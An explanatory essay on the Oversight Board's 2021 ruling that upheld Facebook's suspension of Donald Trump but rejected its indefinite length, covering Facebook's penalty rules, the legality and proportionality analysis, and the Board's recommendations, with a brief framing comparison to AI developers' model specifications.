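# The Oversight Board's 2021 Ruling on Donald Trump's Indefinite Facebook Suspension, and What It Implies for AI Developers

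## Facebook's penalty rules and the suspension of January 2021

On May 5, 2021, the Oversight Board, a body Facebook had created to review its decisions about what people may post, upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook had suspended him after his posts during the January 6 attack on the United States Capitol. The Board rejected the suspension's indefinite length because Facebook's published rules did not provide for a suspension with no end date and no stated conditions for ending it.

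Some people who follow the Board now compare its work with model specifications, the documents in which AI developers publish how they intend their models to behave. Anthropic calls the specification for its Claude models a constitution, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes it as an 84-page document that Anthropic expects to play a "crucial role" in training later models. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) argues that AI companies' policies now offer a more fruitful comparison with courts than Facebook's case law does. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* assesses Anthropic's document from the standpoint of someone who spent four years deciding Facebook and Instagram cases. The Board has also evaluated language models itself, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), though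 according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company other than Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) had publicly shown interest in working with it.

Facebook and AI developers both write rules for themselves and may face emergencies that those rules do not cover. Whether this similarity is enough to support the comparison depends a good deal on what Facebook's rules were in January 2021, which is harder to determine than one might expect.

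### The rules as they stood

Facebook's Community Standards set out what users may not post. Instagram, which the same company owns, had shorter Community Guidelines that linked to these standards. The standard relevant to Trump's case, on "Dangerous Individuals and Organizations", prohibited praise and support for terrorist attacks, hate crimes and other violent events that Facebook had designated. It also prohibited praise for people involved in organized violence.

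Facebook's rules on penalties for accounts, as opposed to posts, were spread across the Terms of Service, the introduction to the Community Standards, a separate standard on account integrity, Facebook's Newsroom and its Help Center, according to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021). The broadest statement was in the Terms of Service, under which Facebook "may suspend or permanently disable access" to an account if it determined that the user had "clearly, seriously, or repeatedly" breached its terms or policies. Instagram's terms gave the company even more discretion, allowing it to withdraw all or part of the service immediately from a user who created risk or legal exposure. The Facebook clause didn't specify how long a suspension could last. Taken alone, it might cover a suspension of any duration, so a user had to read the other texts to learn what the company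 did in practice.

The most useful of these was a Newsroom post, Facebook's *Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2018), published the day the company removed four Pages belonging to the American broadcaster Alex Jones. (A Page is a public presence for an organization or a well-known person; Trump had one.) Every time Facebook removed a post, the person who posted it received a strike, and if the post was on a Page, the Page received one too. The effect of a strike depended on how serious the violation was and on the person's history. Facebook might warn a first offender, and after further violations it might block the account temporarily or remove it. If the content was bad enough, Facebook would remove the account after a single post. During a temporary block, the user could still read Facebook but could not post, comment or like. Facebook took a Page offline if it had too many strikes.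 The company would not publish how many strikes led to a block or a ban, to keep people from gaming the system.

In Jones's case, Facebook first removed four videos from the Pages for hate speech and bullying and blocked him for 30 days as one of their administrators. Users then reported more material there, and within days Facebook had taken down all four Pages. Thirty days seems to have been the usual maximum for a temporary block, since the company's response to the Board, in Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook* (2023), lists standard restrictions of one to thirty days. So Facebook normally responded to a violation by removing the post, suspending the account for a set time, or disabling it permanently. It published the details of how it counted strikes and calculated penalties only after the ruling.

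Since 2016, Facebook had also made exceptions for newsworthy posts, leaving up those that broke the Community Standards if it judged that the public interest in seeing them outweighed the risk of harm. In September 2019, Nick Clegg, the company's vice-president of global affairs, announced in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019) that Facebook would extend this newsworthiness allowance by treating what politicians said as newsworthy and, as a general rule, leaving it up. Clegg argued that voters should judge politicians' words for themselves and that a private company was poorly suited to judging them. The presumption did not cover paid advertisements, and the risk from content that might incite violence could outweigh its public interest. In weighing the two, Facebook would consider factors such as whether an election was under way and whether the country had a free press.

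*Working to Keep Facebook Safe*, by Facebook's head of content policy, Monika Bickert (2018), described cross-check as a second layer of review for some content from prominent Pages and profiles, meant to keep reviewers from removing it or leaving it up by mistake. Facebook applied it to many news organizations and might also use it for celebrities and governments. Bickert denied that it shielded anyone and pointed to Britain First, a far-right group whose cross-checked Page Facebook had removed in March 2018.

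Still, further review can change a decision. Facebook told the Board that reviewers or automated systems had initially marked 20 pieces of content on Trump's accounts as violations, but that it eventually decided none were. The figure does not show how many of those reversals came from cross-check.

Two of Facebook's other answers to the Board were less reliable. Facebook said it had never had a general rule that was more permissive toward political leaders. It may have meant that the Community Standards themselves made no exception for them, but Clegg had announced a presumption in politicians' favor in 2019, and the company dropped it only after the ruling. Facebook also said it had never applied the newsworthiness allowance to Trump's accounts. Meta later corrected this. While compiling data in response to the Board's recommendations, it found that it had granted the allowance to a video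 of a New Hampshire rally, posted on August 15, 2019, in which Trump mocked a private individual's weight. The remark broke the bullying policy, but it was a small part of a long campaign speech that news outlets were sharing widely.

The strike system had little effect on Trump's page either. Before January 6, Facebook had found five violations in the page's unpaid posts, three within the previous year. It removed the posts but did not penalize the account. According to the Oversight Board, the page had received one strike, for an August 2020 post that broke the COVID-19 misinformation rule, and Facebook did not explain why the other removals had not led to strikes. Each of them should have counted under the system as Facebook described it in 2018.

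Facebook had acted against powerful officials before. In a March 2021 letter to members of Congress, Facebook (2021) cited its removal of Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's armed forces, in 2018 and of the entire Myanmar military in February 2021. Its published rules clearly included removal from the platform as a penalty.

### The Board and the test it applies

Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) sets out the Board's structure. Facebook funds the Board through a trust and appoints the trustees, who appoint the Board's members and approve its budget. This arrangement makes the Board partly independent of Facebook. Members' pay does not depend on how they decide cases, and the trustees may remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. However, Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other initial candidates jointly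 with them. The Board began taking cases in October 2020 and had not yet published a decision when it received the Trump case.

Facebook can bring a case to the Board, as can a user who has exhausted Facebook's own appeals. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, prepares the decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. Panel members may remain anonymous. The decision binds Facebook, which must carry it out promptly unless doing so could break the law. Policy recommendations do not bind Facebook, but it must consider them and respond. The Board still described its powers this way in July 2026.

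Under the charter, the Board may interpret Facebook's policies in light of the company's stated values, instruct Facebook to allow or remove content, and uphold or reverse a designation that led to enforcement. It has only the powers the charter expressly defines, and these do not cover account suspensions. However, Facebook could refer questions that went beyond whether a piece of content should stay up, and it referred the question of Trump's accounts to the Board in this way.

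The charter also directs the Board to human rights norms that protect free expression. To apply them, the Board uses a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. Its third paragraph permits only restrictions that "are provided by law and are necessary" for certain purposes (quoted in Centre for Law and Democracy, *Restrictions on Freedom of Expression*, 2026). The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011).

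Legality requires that a rule provide for the restriction. The rule must be accessible to the public and precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. It must also guide those who enforce it, and it may not give them "unfettered discretion". The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, and the treaty allows only these: respect for the rights or reputations of others, and the protection of national security, public order, public health or public morals. Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which means among other things that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim. A restriction must meet all of these conditions, so one that is necessary, proportionate and has a legitimate aim still fails if no adequate rule provides for it.

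The treaty binds states, not companies like Facebook. The Board applies it to Facebook through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework for companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Facebook had already committed to the framework, and it reaffirmed that commitment in a corporate human rights policy on March 16, 2021, while the Trump case was pending. When applying the test, the Board uses Facebook's published policies in place of law. The substitution is imperfect because a company can rewrite its policies whenever it likes, without a legislature's approval.

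### January 6 to January 21, 2021

Congress met on January 6 to count the electoral votes from the November 2020 presidential election, which Trump had lost to Joe Biden. For weeks Trump had claimed without evidence that the election was stolen, and he had used his Facebook page to advertise a protest in Washington on the day of the count. After Trump spoke at a rally near the White House, a crowd broke into the Capitol. Five people died and many more were injured. Trump's page had at least 35 million followers at the time, and his Instagram account at least 24 million.

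At 4:21 pm Eastern time, while the riot was still going on, Trump posted a one-minute video on Facebook and Instagram. He repeatedly told the crowd to go home and repeated the claim that the election was stolen. He also said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later, at 5:41 pm. At 6:07 pm, as police were securing the Capitol, Trump posted a written statement on Facebook about "great patriots" who had lost their victory. The statement again told people to go home in peace and ended with the words "remember this day forever". Eight minutes later, at 6:15 pm, Facebook removed the statement and blocked Trump from posting on Facebook or Instagram for 24 hours.

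That evening, two Facebook vice-presidents, Rosen and Bickert (2021), wrote in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington* that the company was treating the events as an emergency and that Trump's two posts, on balance, added to the risk of ongoing violence. Facebook (2021) then announced at 6:28 pm Pacific time, more than three hours after imposing the block, that it had found two policy violations on Trump's page and that they would result in a 24-hour "feature block". Up to this point, the company was following its ordinary penalty system, in which a violation led to a short block with a known end.

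The next morning, Facebook went outside that system. At 8:05 am Pacific time, about seven hours before the block was due to end, Rosen and Bickert announced that Facebook was extending it "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks". Axios' *Facebook extends Trump ban indefinitely over incitement of violence* (2021) reprinted a post in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, used the same words and added "until the peaceful transition of power is complete". He justified the extension by saying that Trump had used the platform to incite violent insurrection against an elected government.

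This wording left Facebook's commitment unclear. Two weeks was a minimum. The phrase about the transition seems to set an end point, which Biden's inauguration on January 20 would have met. But "indefinitely" suggested that the block had no set end, and Facebook did not lift it after the inauguration. From then on, the company had announced no conditions for either letting Trump return or banning him permanently. His page and Instagram account stayed visible to the public, with no notice that Facebook had restricted them.

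Facebook referred the suspension to the Board on January 21. In *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board*, Clegg defended the decision to suspend Trump as "necessary and right" and said that the suspension would continue indefinitely while the Board deliberated. He argued that unprecedented events had called for unprecedented action. He also agreed with critics that private companies should not make such decisions on their own. He would have preferred a framework from democratically accountable lawmakers, but without one, "there are decisions that we cannot duck".

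### What Facebook and Trump told the Board

Facebook asked the Board whether, considering Facebook's values, specifically its commitment to voice and safety, the company had correctly decided on January 7 to bar Trump from posting indefinitely. It also asked for observations or recommendations about suspensions when the user is a political leader. The first question combined two decisions, to keep Trump off the platform and to set no time limit, and the Board later reached different conclusions about them.

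Facebook judged the posts under its existing rule against praising designated violent events and people engaged in organized violence. It accepted that Trump had asked people to go home in peace, but noted that he had also repeated the allegations of fraud and suggested that he and the crowd had a common purpose. Given the violence under way, Facebook took "We love you. You're very special" as praise for people who were breaking the law. It understood "great patriots" in the written statement to mean the people who had stormed the building.

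Facebook's defense of the penalty was looser. It said that it usually removes a Page for severe or repeated violations rather than only blocking it from posting, but that it may treat a Page like a personal profile when one person speaks through it, as Trump did. This explained the 24-hour block. For anything longer, Facebook said that it goes beyond its "standard enforcement protocols" when it sees an urgent and serious risk to safety. In such cases, according to the Oversight Board's summary, the company considers every tool it has, including permanent bans, and chooses the one that best suits the circumstances. It added that these actions remain grounded in the Community Standards and that it tries to share its reasoning with the public, often in the Newsroom. This explanation describes Facebook's discretion but doesn't indicate how long an emergency measure might last.

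Facebook judged that 24 hours was too short to address the risk of Trump contributing to further violence. To explain why the suspension had outlasted the inauguration, it cited a bulletin in which the Department of Homeland Security warned that a heightened threat would persist for weeks. The bulletin, dated January 27, supports keeping the suspension but cannot have been a reason for imposing it. Facebook also said that a permanent ban might be appropriate even after the danger had passed. It mentioned the gravity of the violations, Trump's continued insistence that Biden's election was fraudulent, the other misinformation he had shared, and that he was no longer president. Because these questions were unsettled, the company wanted to keep the "operational flexibility" to take further action, up to a permanent ban.

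Facebook also cited human rights law. It said Article 19 permits necessary and proportionate restrictions in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and the District of Columbia had declared an emergency on January 6. Facebook had also considered the six factors in the Rabat Plan of Action, UN-backed guidance on when incitement to hatred is serious enough for criminal punishment. The factors are the context, the speaker's status, intent, content and form, the reach of the speech, and the imminence of harm.

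Facebook was less forthcoming about its own part in the events. The Board asked it 46 questions, and it declined to answer seven and only partially answered two. The questions it did not fully answer included how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had studied those design decisions in relation to January 6. Its grounds for refusing included legal privilege, privacy and the view that the Board did not reasonably need the information. The Board also received 9,666 public comments, all but 278 of them from the United States and Canada.

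When Facebook refers a case, the Board gives the person responsible for the content a chance to submit a statement. Trump's came through the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal organization, and an administrator of the page. It asked the Board to reverse the suspension and mostly disputed that Trump's words were dangerous. It argued that nobody could regard the two posts as a threat or an incitement, because they had called for peace and for respect toward the police. It also said that when Trump spoke of fighting at the rally, he meant lawful political engagement. The statement claimed that "outside forces" had most probably set off the break-in, and it accused the Oath Keepers, an armed group, of using the rally for their own purposes. These claims are hard to reconcile with what some of the rioters said. One told the *Washington Post* that he had thought he was following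 his president, who had asked people to be there.

The statement also urged the Board to defer to American law and to interpret each part of the three-part test by the standards of the US Constitution. American courts protect hyperbole and many false statements of fact, and they apply a very strict standard to laws that burden political speech. Trump's side accepted that public safety is a legitimate aim, but it denied that his words had endangered anyone and called the penalty disproportionate. However, the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Trump's side tried to answer this objection by pointing to Facebook's market dominance and its importance to public debate.

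Another objection in the statement was brief but had more bearing on what followed. When Facebook referred the case, it explained the indefinite suspension by the need for a peaceful transfer of power. Trump's side called this a "new ad hoc rule" that was overly vague and was "non-existent until after the events that Facebook used to justify it". The objection fails against the removal of the posts, because Facebook took them down under an existing rule. It is much stronger against the length of the suspension, because nothing in the published penalty rules tied the length of a suspension to a transfer of power or any similar event.

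## The ruling of May 5, 2021

The Board agreed with part of that objection. It held that Trump had broken an existing rule, but that Facebook's rules did not include the penalty it gave him. *Former President Trump's suspension*, the full decision, explains the Board's reasons. It opens with a summary, but the Board notes that its summaries have no precedential value, so anyone applying the ruling to another case has to work from the full text.

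The Board presented most of the decision as the view of all its members and attributed some passages to a majority or a minority. It did not name the members on either side or publish the vote. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* states that all members can comment on a panel's draft before the full Board votes. A minority view may therefore have come from members outside the five-person panel that drafted the decision.

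### The posts and the rule they broke

The Board agreed with Facebook that both posts violated the standard on Dangerous Individuals and Organizations, and explained why in only a few sentences. Facebook had designated the storming of the Capitol as a "violating event", so its ban on praise covered the riot and the people taking part in it. Like Facebook, the Board read phrases such as "We love you" and "great patriots" as praise or support for people whose violence was still going on.

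The published standard referred to "violating events", but Facebook told the Board that it had removed the posts for praising a designated "violent" event. Facebook explained that it counts violent events as violating events, and the Board noted this without pursuing the small difference in wording. The Board gave Facebook some freedom to interpret a published rule, but it was much stricter about the penalty because it could find no published rule for it.

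Facebook's separate standard on Violence and Incitement prohibited, among other things, advocating violence because of an election's outcome and spreading misinformation that contributes to a risk of imminent violence. A minority of the Board would have found that Trump broke this standard too. It considered his claims that the election had been "stolen from us", together with his praise for the rioters, to be calls for action and dangerous misinformation. The majority declined to decide whether he had broken the standard, because Facebook had not relied on it and a second violation would not have changed the outcome.

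The Board therefore never ruled on whether Trump had incited violence under Facebook's rules, although incitement was the reason Zuckerberg gave publicly on January 7. It upheld a penalty for the narrower charge of praising rioters. The majority's restraint is consistent with the rest of the ruling. If the question is whether a company followed its own rules, it makes sense to judge the company by the rule it actually used.

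The Board considered the violations severe. People had died in the riot, lawmakers had been in serious danger, and the attack had disrupted the electoral vote count. The Board also found that restricting Trump's accounts was consistent with Facebook's stated values of "Voice" and "Safety". A minority wanted to add "Dignity", because it thought Trump's earlier posts had contributed to racial tension and that this history affected how people understood his January 6 posts.

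The Board also commented on cross-check and the newsworthiness allowance. Facebook maintained that the same rules applied to prominent users and everyone else. The Board replied that different processes may still produce different results, and that Facebook had published so little about cross-check and the allowance that people suspected political or commercial motives.

### Legality

Trump's side had asked the Board to defer to American law. The Board declined to apply the First Amendment, but it pointed out that American courts similarly require government restrictions on speech to avoid vagueness, serve an important purpose, and be narrowly tailored to the harm. An open-ended penalty would probably have failed the American test too.

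The Board also wrote that although political figures have no greater right to speak than anyone else, restricting their speech can harm the rights of people who want to hear from them, including their opponents. It held Facebook, a private company, to a test written for governments partly because Facebook was, in the Board's words, a "virtually indispensable medium" for political discourse, especially around elections.

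Legality, the first part of that test, has two purposes: to give users notice and to limit the people who enforce the rule. The Board called the limit on enforcers "equally important" and warned that unfettered discretion can lead to selective enforcement. It had already written in an earlier case, *Claimed COVID cure*, that a restriction must give proper notice to individuals and to those who carry it out.

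A rule can tell users where they stand without constraining the company that enforces it. For example, a company could announce that it might close any account at any time for any reason. The distinction matters in Trump's case because the content rule and the penalty had different weaknesses.

#### The content rule

The Board had already criticized the content rule. In October 2020, a Facebook user posted a quotation about manipulating people's emotions and wrongly attributed it to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The user meant it as a comparison with Trump's presidency, and friends who commented seem to have understood it that way. Facebook removed the post under an internal instruction to treat any quotation from a designated person as support for that person unless the user added something to show otherwise. The published standard did not include this instruction.

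The Oversight Board found in *Nazi quote* (2021) that the standard failed the legality test. Facebook had not given clear examples of "praise" and "support", published a list of the people and organizations it considered dangerous, or even examples of them, or explained how it determined a user's intent. The Board published this decision on January 28, 2021, a week after Facebook referred Trump's case. In May, it repeated that the clarity of the standard left "much to be desired", and cited similar concerns from the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert.

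Yet the Board upheld the use of the same standard against Trump. It asked whether the vagueness made any difference on the facts of the case, as it had in *Armenians in Azerbaijan*. In that case, a user had called Azerbaijanis "taziks", a Russian word for wash bowls that plays on an ethnic slur. The Board accepted that a phrase in the hate speech rule like "inherently offensive" might be too subjective for a contested case, but it thought this word was plainly an insult. It also noticed that the user had put punctuation between the letters, apparently to evade Facebook's automated detection, which suggested that the user knew the word was prohibited.

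By the same reasoning, Trump's posts differ from the Goebbels quotation. In the Goebbels case, whether quoting someone counted as praising them depended on an instruction that users could not read. Telling rioters "We love you" during the riot is praise on almost any reading, even if the speaker also asks them to go home. The Board concluded that, on these facts, the policy gave Trump adequate notice and Facebook's staff adequate guidance.

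The ban covered events that Facebook had designated, but Facebook did not publish its designations, so Trump could not have looked this one up. The Board also did not state when on January 6 the company had made it. The Board reasoned that a reader could have predicted the designation because the riot "fell squarely within the types of harmful events" in the published policy. This seems reasonable for a violent attack on a legislature, but it would be a weaker argument for a more ambiguous event, such as a large protest in which a few people threw stones.

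#### The penalty

The Board started with the texts in which Facebook explained its account restrictions. It wrote that because the penalty rules were scattered, users would find it hard to understand why and when Facebook restricts accounts. The Board had complained of a similar patchwork in the COVID case, where Facebook had announced in its Newsroom that it would remove misinformation that "could contribute" to imminent harm, while the Community Standards covered only misinformation that "contributes" to it. The scattering was a legality concern in itself, but the decisive one was that the rules, even read together, described only suspensions for a set time and permanent disabling, not indefinite suspension.

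The findings that decided the issue take up only a few lines:

- The Community Standards did not describe indefinite restrictions.
- It was unclear what standards would trigger one.
- It was equally unclear what standards Facebook would use to maintain or remove one.
- Facebook provided no information about having imposed an indefinite suspension in any other case.

The last of these is about Facebook's practice rather than the text of its rules, but it probably mattered. A record of earlier cases could have made up for some of what the rules lacked, because users could have seen how Facebook had treated others and Facebook could have shown that it was treating Trump the same way. The Board also seems to have put the burden of proof on Facebook. The United Nations Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment No. 34 that a government that restricts speech has to demonstrate its legal basis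 for doing so, including details of the law it relied on.

Facebook had an argument for the indefinite suspension in its Terms of Service, where the suspension clause set no maximum length. The Board quoted this clause among the relevant standards but did not discuss it in its analysis of legality. It may have thought the answer obvious. If "suspend" authorized a suspension of any length, on any conditions or none, the clause would give Facebook the kind of discretion that the legality requirement is meant to prevent.

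Another possible defense is that Facebook could have banned Trump permanently, so he has little reason to complain about a lesser penalty. This argument has some force as a point about notice. Anyone who read the terms knew that they could permanently lose their account for a serious violation, and Trump would probably have written the same posts even if Facebook had also published a rule on indefinite suspensions.

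The case against the indefinite suspension rests mainly on what it allowed Facebook to do, and less on what Trump could have known beforehand. When Facebook bans someone permanently, it takes a position that it then has to defend. When it suspends someone for 30 days, the user comes back unless the company decides otherwise and gives a reason. An indefinite suspension requires neither a position nor a reason. Facebook could restore the account when that became convenient, or leave it suspended, and the user could never show that the company had broken a rule.

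The Oversight Board also considered Facebook's other users, writing that limits on discretion are needed to distinguish its legitimate use from cases "around the world" in which Facebook might silence harmless speech or delay action needed to keep people safe. Unlimited discretion can therefore lead to too little enforcement as well as too much, and Facebook's leniency toward Trump's page before January 6 is arguably an example of too little.

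The Board recognized that Facebook needs some discretion to suspend accounts in urgent situations like that of January, and it did not require the company to have a rule ready for every emergency. But it objected that users "cannot be left in a state of uncertainty for an indefinite time". It did not set a maximum period for that uncertainty. The indefinite suspension had lasted 118 days by the day of the ruling.

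The Board faulted Facebook for imposing an indefinite suspension as well as for letting it continue, so on January 7 the company should presumably have set an end date or criteria for lifting it. That is a lot to ask of a decision executives made overnight, but Facebook could have announced a 30-day suspension, its usual maximum, and promised to reassess the danger before it expired.

### Legitimate aim

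The requirement of a legitimate aim was the easiest part of the test, since Trump's side had not disputed that public safety is one. The Board found that the rule against praising violent events served public order and the rights of others, including the rights to life, to security, and to take part in elections whose results are respected and carried out. It added that an aim is not legitimate if a company uses it as a pretext, for example by citing security to remove speech it merely finds disagreeable.

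The Board tested only the aim of the content rule here, and did not separately test Facebook's aim in leaving the suspension open-ended. Facebook had told the Board that it wanted to retain "operational flexibility", which is not among the aims the treaty allows.

### Necessity and proportionality

Besides shortening a long suspension, a platform has other less intrusive options. The Board thought Facebook should, where possible, try milder measures before removing posts or restricting accounts. At a minimum, it should have effective ways to avoid amplifying speech that poses a risk of imminent violence. If Facebook's systems were spreading Trump's claims about the election, changing those systems in November might have made the suspension in January unnecessary.

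The Board asked Facebook whether its own design had amplified Trump's posts. Facebook had told the Board that Trump's repeated attacks on the integrity of the election were an "extraordinary abuse of the platform", but it did not fully answer nine of the Board's questions, including those about amplification. It also seems to have withheld information about violating posts by Trump's followers, the suspension of other political figures, whether officeholders or their staff had contacted the company about Trump's accounts, and whether suspending an account affects advertisers' ability to target its followers.

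Some of these questions were central to the case. Answers about other suspended politicians would have helped the Board judge whether Facebook was treating Trump consistently, and answers about contacts from officeholders might have revealed political pressure. The Board acknowledged that without answers about amplification, it was difficult to assess whether milder measures taken earlier might have been enough. It did not count the missing answers against Facebook in its decision, and narrowed what it called the "crucial question" to whether restricting the accounts on January 6 and 7 was necessary. By then the riot had begun, and it was too late for anything Facebook might have done in November.

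#### The Rabat factors

To answer that question, the Board used the six factors of the Rabat Plan of Action, as Facebook had. Besides the two posts, it considered what Trump had written and said since the election, on Facebook and elsewhere.

For two months, Trump had made unfounded claims that the election had been stolen. His campaign had taken these claims to court with little or no evidence, and the courts had consistently rejected them, but he kept repeating them with the authority of a head of state. He had promised supporters that the protest on January 6 would be "wild", and that day he urged them to march to the Capitol. When Facebook extended the block on January 7, the situation was still volatile, and the District of Columbia had taken steps to warn of a heightened risk of violence.

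Trump's status as president gave his words unusual credibility. The Board also saw a danger in that status because a head of state's followers may conclude that they can act with impunity. It measured the posts' reach by his tens of millions of followers and noted that news media and prominent supporters regularly spread his posts to many more people.

On content and form, the Board acknowledged that both posts called on people to go home peacefully. But the posts also praised the rioters and repeated the claim of a stolen election, which some rioters reportedly saw as justifying their actions. The Board called the appeal for peace "seemingly perfunctory" and found that it was not enough to remove the risk created by the rest of the posts.

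Harm was clearly imminent. As Trump posted, rioters were moving through the halls of Congress and members were pleading with him to calm the situation. The attack delayed the count by several hours. The posts came too late to have caused the break-in, but the Board identified a danger that the president's support would legitimize the violence and encourage more of it.

The Board had the most difficulty with intent. It wrote that it could not conclusively assess Trump's intentions, and found only that he "likely knew or should have known" that his words risked legitimizing or encouraging violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, published by the United Nations, sets a stricter standard, under which negligence and recklessness are not enough for a criminal offence. "Should have known" is the usual language of negligence, so the Board's finding on intent would probably not have supported a conviction.

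The Board could still use the factors as it did, because losing a Facebook account is much less serious than a criminal sentence. It used them to judge how dangerous the speech was, and an audience may react to a president's words the same way whatever he meant by them. But it applied a looser version of the test than the name suggests. The majority's position was also slightly odd, because it used a test for incitement to measure how severe the violation was after declining to decide whether Trump had broken Facebook's rule on incitement.

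Based on these factors, the Board concluded that the block on January 6 and its extension on January 7 were necessary and proportionate. The evidence is stronger for the evening of the riot than for the next day, for which the Board relied mostly on the general volatility. The Board did not decide whether the suspension was still proportionate in February or in May.

A minority of the Board thought that the events of January 6 alone could justify a long suspension or a permanent ban, but that Facebook should also have considered how Trump used the platform before the election. It mentioned his post of May 28, 2020, during protests for racial justice, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", and several posts about the "China Virus". The Rabat Plan does list the frequency and quantity of harmful communications among the factors that can show severity. The minority thought the penalty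 should deter other political leaders and, where appropriate, give the user a chance at rehabilitation. The majority did not comment on the earlier posts.

### The suspension without its length

The Board's website lists the outcome as "upheld". In its annual report, the Board is more exact, saying that it upheld the initial suspension but reversed the decision to leave its duration indefinite. *Facebook's Oversight Board decision on former President Trump's suspension* (Cabrera Blázquez, 2021), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Strasbourg body that follows media law, reports the same two findings.

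The Board could uphold the suspension and reject its indefinite length only because it judged the two separately. Facebook's published rules gave it a basis for keeping Trump off the platforms for longer than 24 hours, and the facts justified doing so, but the rules gave no basis for a suspension with no end date. Facebook had announced a single measure, and a stricter reviewer might have reasoned that the whole measure failed the legality test and that Trump should therefore return at once.

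This helps in an emergency, because a company that acts quickly against a real danger does not lose the whole measure for getting its form wrong. But the company also faces few consequences for the mistake. The Board did not order Facebook to restore Trump's accounts while the company reconsidered the penalty, so nothing changed for him on May 5.

The ruling is less clear on whether a suspension needs an end date or whether published criteria for ending it would be enough. The Board objected to keeping a user off the platform "for an undefined period, with no criteria" for restoring the account. Read literally, this objection applies only to suspensions that lack both, so one that lasted until the authorities lifted a state of emergency might be acceptable. Elsewhere, the Board asked for a "defined penalty", and its recommendations referred to "determinate" and "time-bound" suspensions, which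 suggests that it wanted dates. Trump's suspension had neither a date nor criteria, so the Board did not have to decide whether criteria alone would be enough.

#### The order to Facebook

The Board refused to choose the penalty itself. It wrote that Facebook was responsible for creating penalties and telling users about them, while the Board's job was to check that the company's rules and processes were consistent with its policies, its values and its human rights commitments. The Board said Facebook was seeking to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a penalty without standards and then asking the Board to settle the matter. In remarks that the Board reprinted, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, said that Facebook "can't invent penalties as they go along".

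Facebook had six months, until early November 2021, to reexamine what the Board called an "arbitrary penalty" and replace it. It had to base the new penalty on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm. The penalty also had to be consistent with Facebook's rules for severe violations and with its rules for other users. The rules for severe violations had to be clear, necessary and proportionate. Since the Board had just found the penalty rules unclear, Facebook could hardly comply without improving them. If Facebook decided to restore Trump's accounts, it had to apply its rules to that decision, including any changes it made in response to the Board's recommendations, and deal promptly with any new violations.

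Of the two criteria, gravity concerns what Trump had done, which would not change, while the prospect of future harm depends on conditions at the time of the decision, which might be quite different in November than in January. The Board did not explain how to weigh one against the other, so Facebook could choose anything from a fairly short suspension to a permanent ban. This latitude became one of the complaints about the order.

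A minority of the Board wanted to include minimum conditions for Trump's return. It started from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should help remedy harms it has contributed to. To keep the harm from happening again, Facebook would have to assess whether restoring the accounts posed a serious risk of inciting imminent violence, discrimination or other lawless action. Facebook should be satisfied, for example, that Trump had stopped making unfounded claims of election fraud in the manner that had justified the suspension. The minority also thought that suspended users who want to return should recognize their wrongdoing and commit to following the rules. In Trump's case, Facebook should aim to ensure that he withdrew his praise for the rioters.

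The majority preferred to give its guidance on reinstatement as a recommendation, which Facebook was free to reject. Its version kept the assessment of risk but dropped the admission of wrongdoing and the withdrawal of praise. A platform can observe whether someone keeps making dangerous claims, but requiring a politician to recant before speaking again comes close to policing opinion. The minority's list, however, would have told Trump what he had to do to get his accounts back, which the indefinite suspension had never done.

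### The recommendations

Facebook had asked for advice on suspending political leaders, and the Board responded with a long policy statement. In its reply, Facebook (2021) counted 19 recommendations, which were not binding. While the order to replace the penalty applied only to Trump, the recommendations addressed the discretion that had allowed Facebook to create such a penalty.

The Board doubted that "political leader" was a useful category, because other users with large audiences can also cause serious harm. Facebook defined the term as elected or appointed officials and people actively running for office. The Board wanted Facebook to apply the same rules to everyone and consider how much influence a user has over others. It limited this advice to matters of public safety.

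The Board's most basic request was for a clear, accessible explanation of Facebook's strikes and penalties in the Community Standards and Instagram's Community Guidelines. Users should be able to learn when Facebook issues a strike, what exceptions it makes, and how it calculates a penalty. They should also see their own strikes and what another violation would lead to. This conflicted with Facebook's position since 2018 that publishing the thresholds would help people game the system, a worry the Board did not address directly. The Board also asked Facebook to report how many profiles, pages and accounts it restricts, with the reasons and a breakdown by region and country, so that outsiders could compare the written rules with what the company does.

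The Board recommended that Facebook publicly explain its rules for penalizing the accounts of influential users. If Facebook suspends such a user for a limited time to reduce a risk of significant harm, it should assess before the suspension ends whether the risk has receded. If the user still poses a serious risk of inciting imminent violence, discrimination or other lawless action, Facebook should impose another time-limited suspension when this is necessary and proportionate.

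In principle, Facebook could keep someone off the platform indefinitely by repeatedly renewing such suspensions. But under the Board's scheme, the user returns unless the company reviews the evidence again and finds a serious risk. After January 7, Trump stayed off the platform unless Facebook decided to let him back.

The Board's advice on heads of state and other high officials was in some ways tougher than Facebook's practice had been. If such a person repeatedly posts messages that pose a risk of harm under human rights norms, the Board said, Facebook should suspend the account for a "determinate period" long enough to protect against imminent harm and deter misconduct, and in appropriate cases may delete it. When an influential user's posts are likely to cause imminent harm, Facebook should prioritize acting quickly over the posts' newsworthiness. The Board also advised Facebook not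 to be misled by superficial appeals for peace in otherwise inflammatory messages, which is how the Board had understood Trump's posts.

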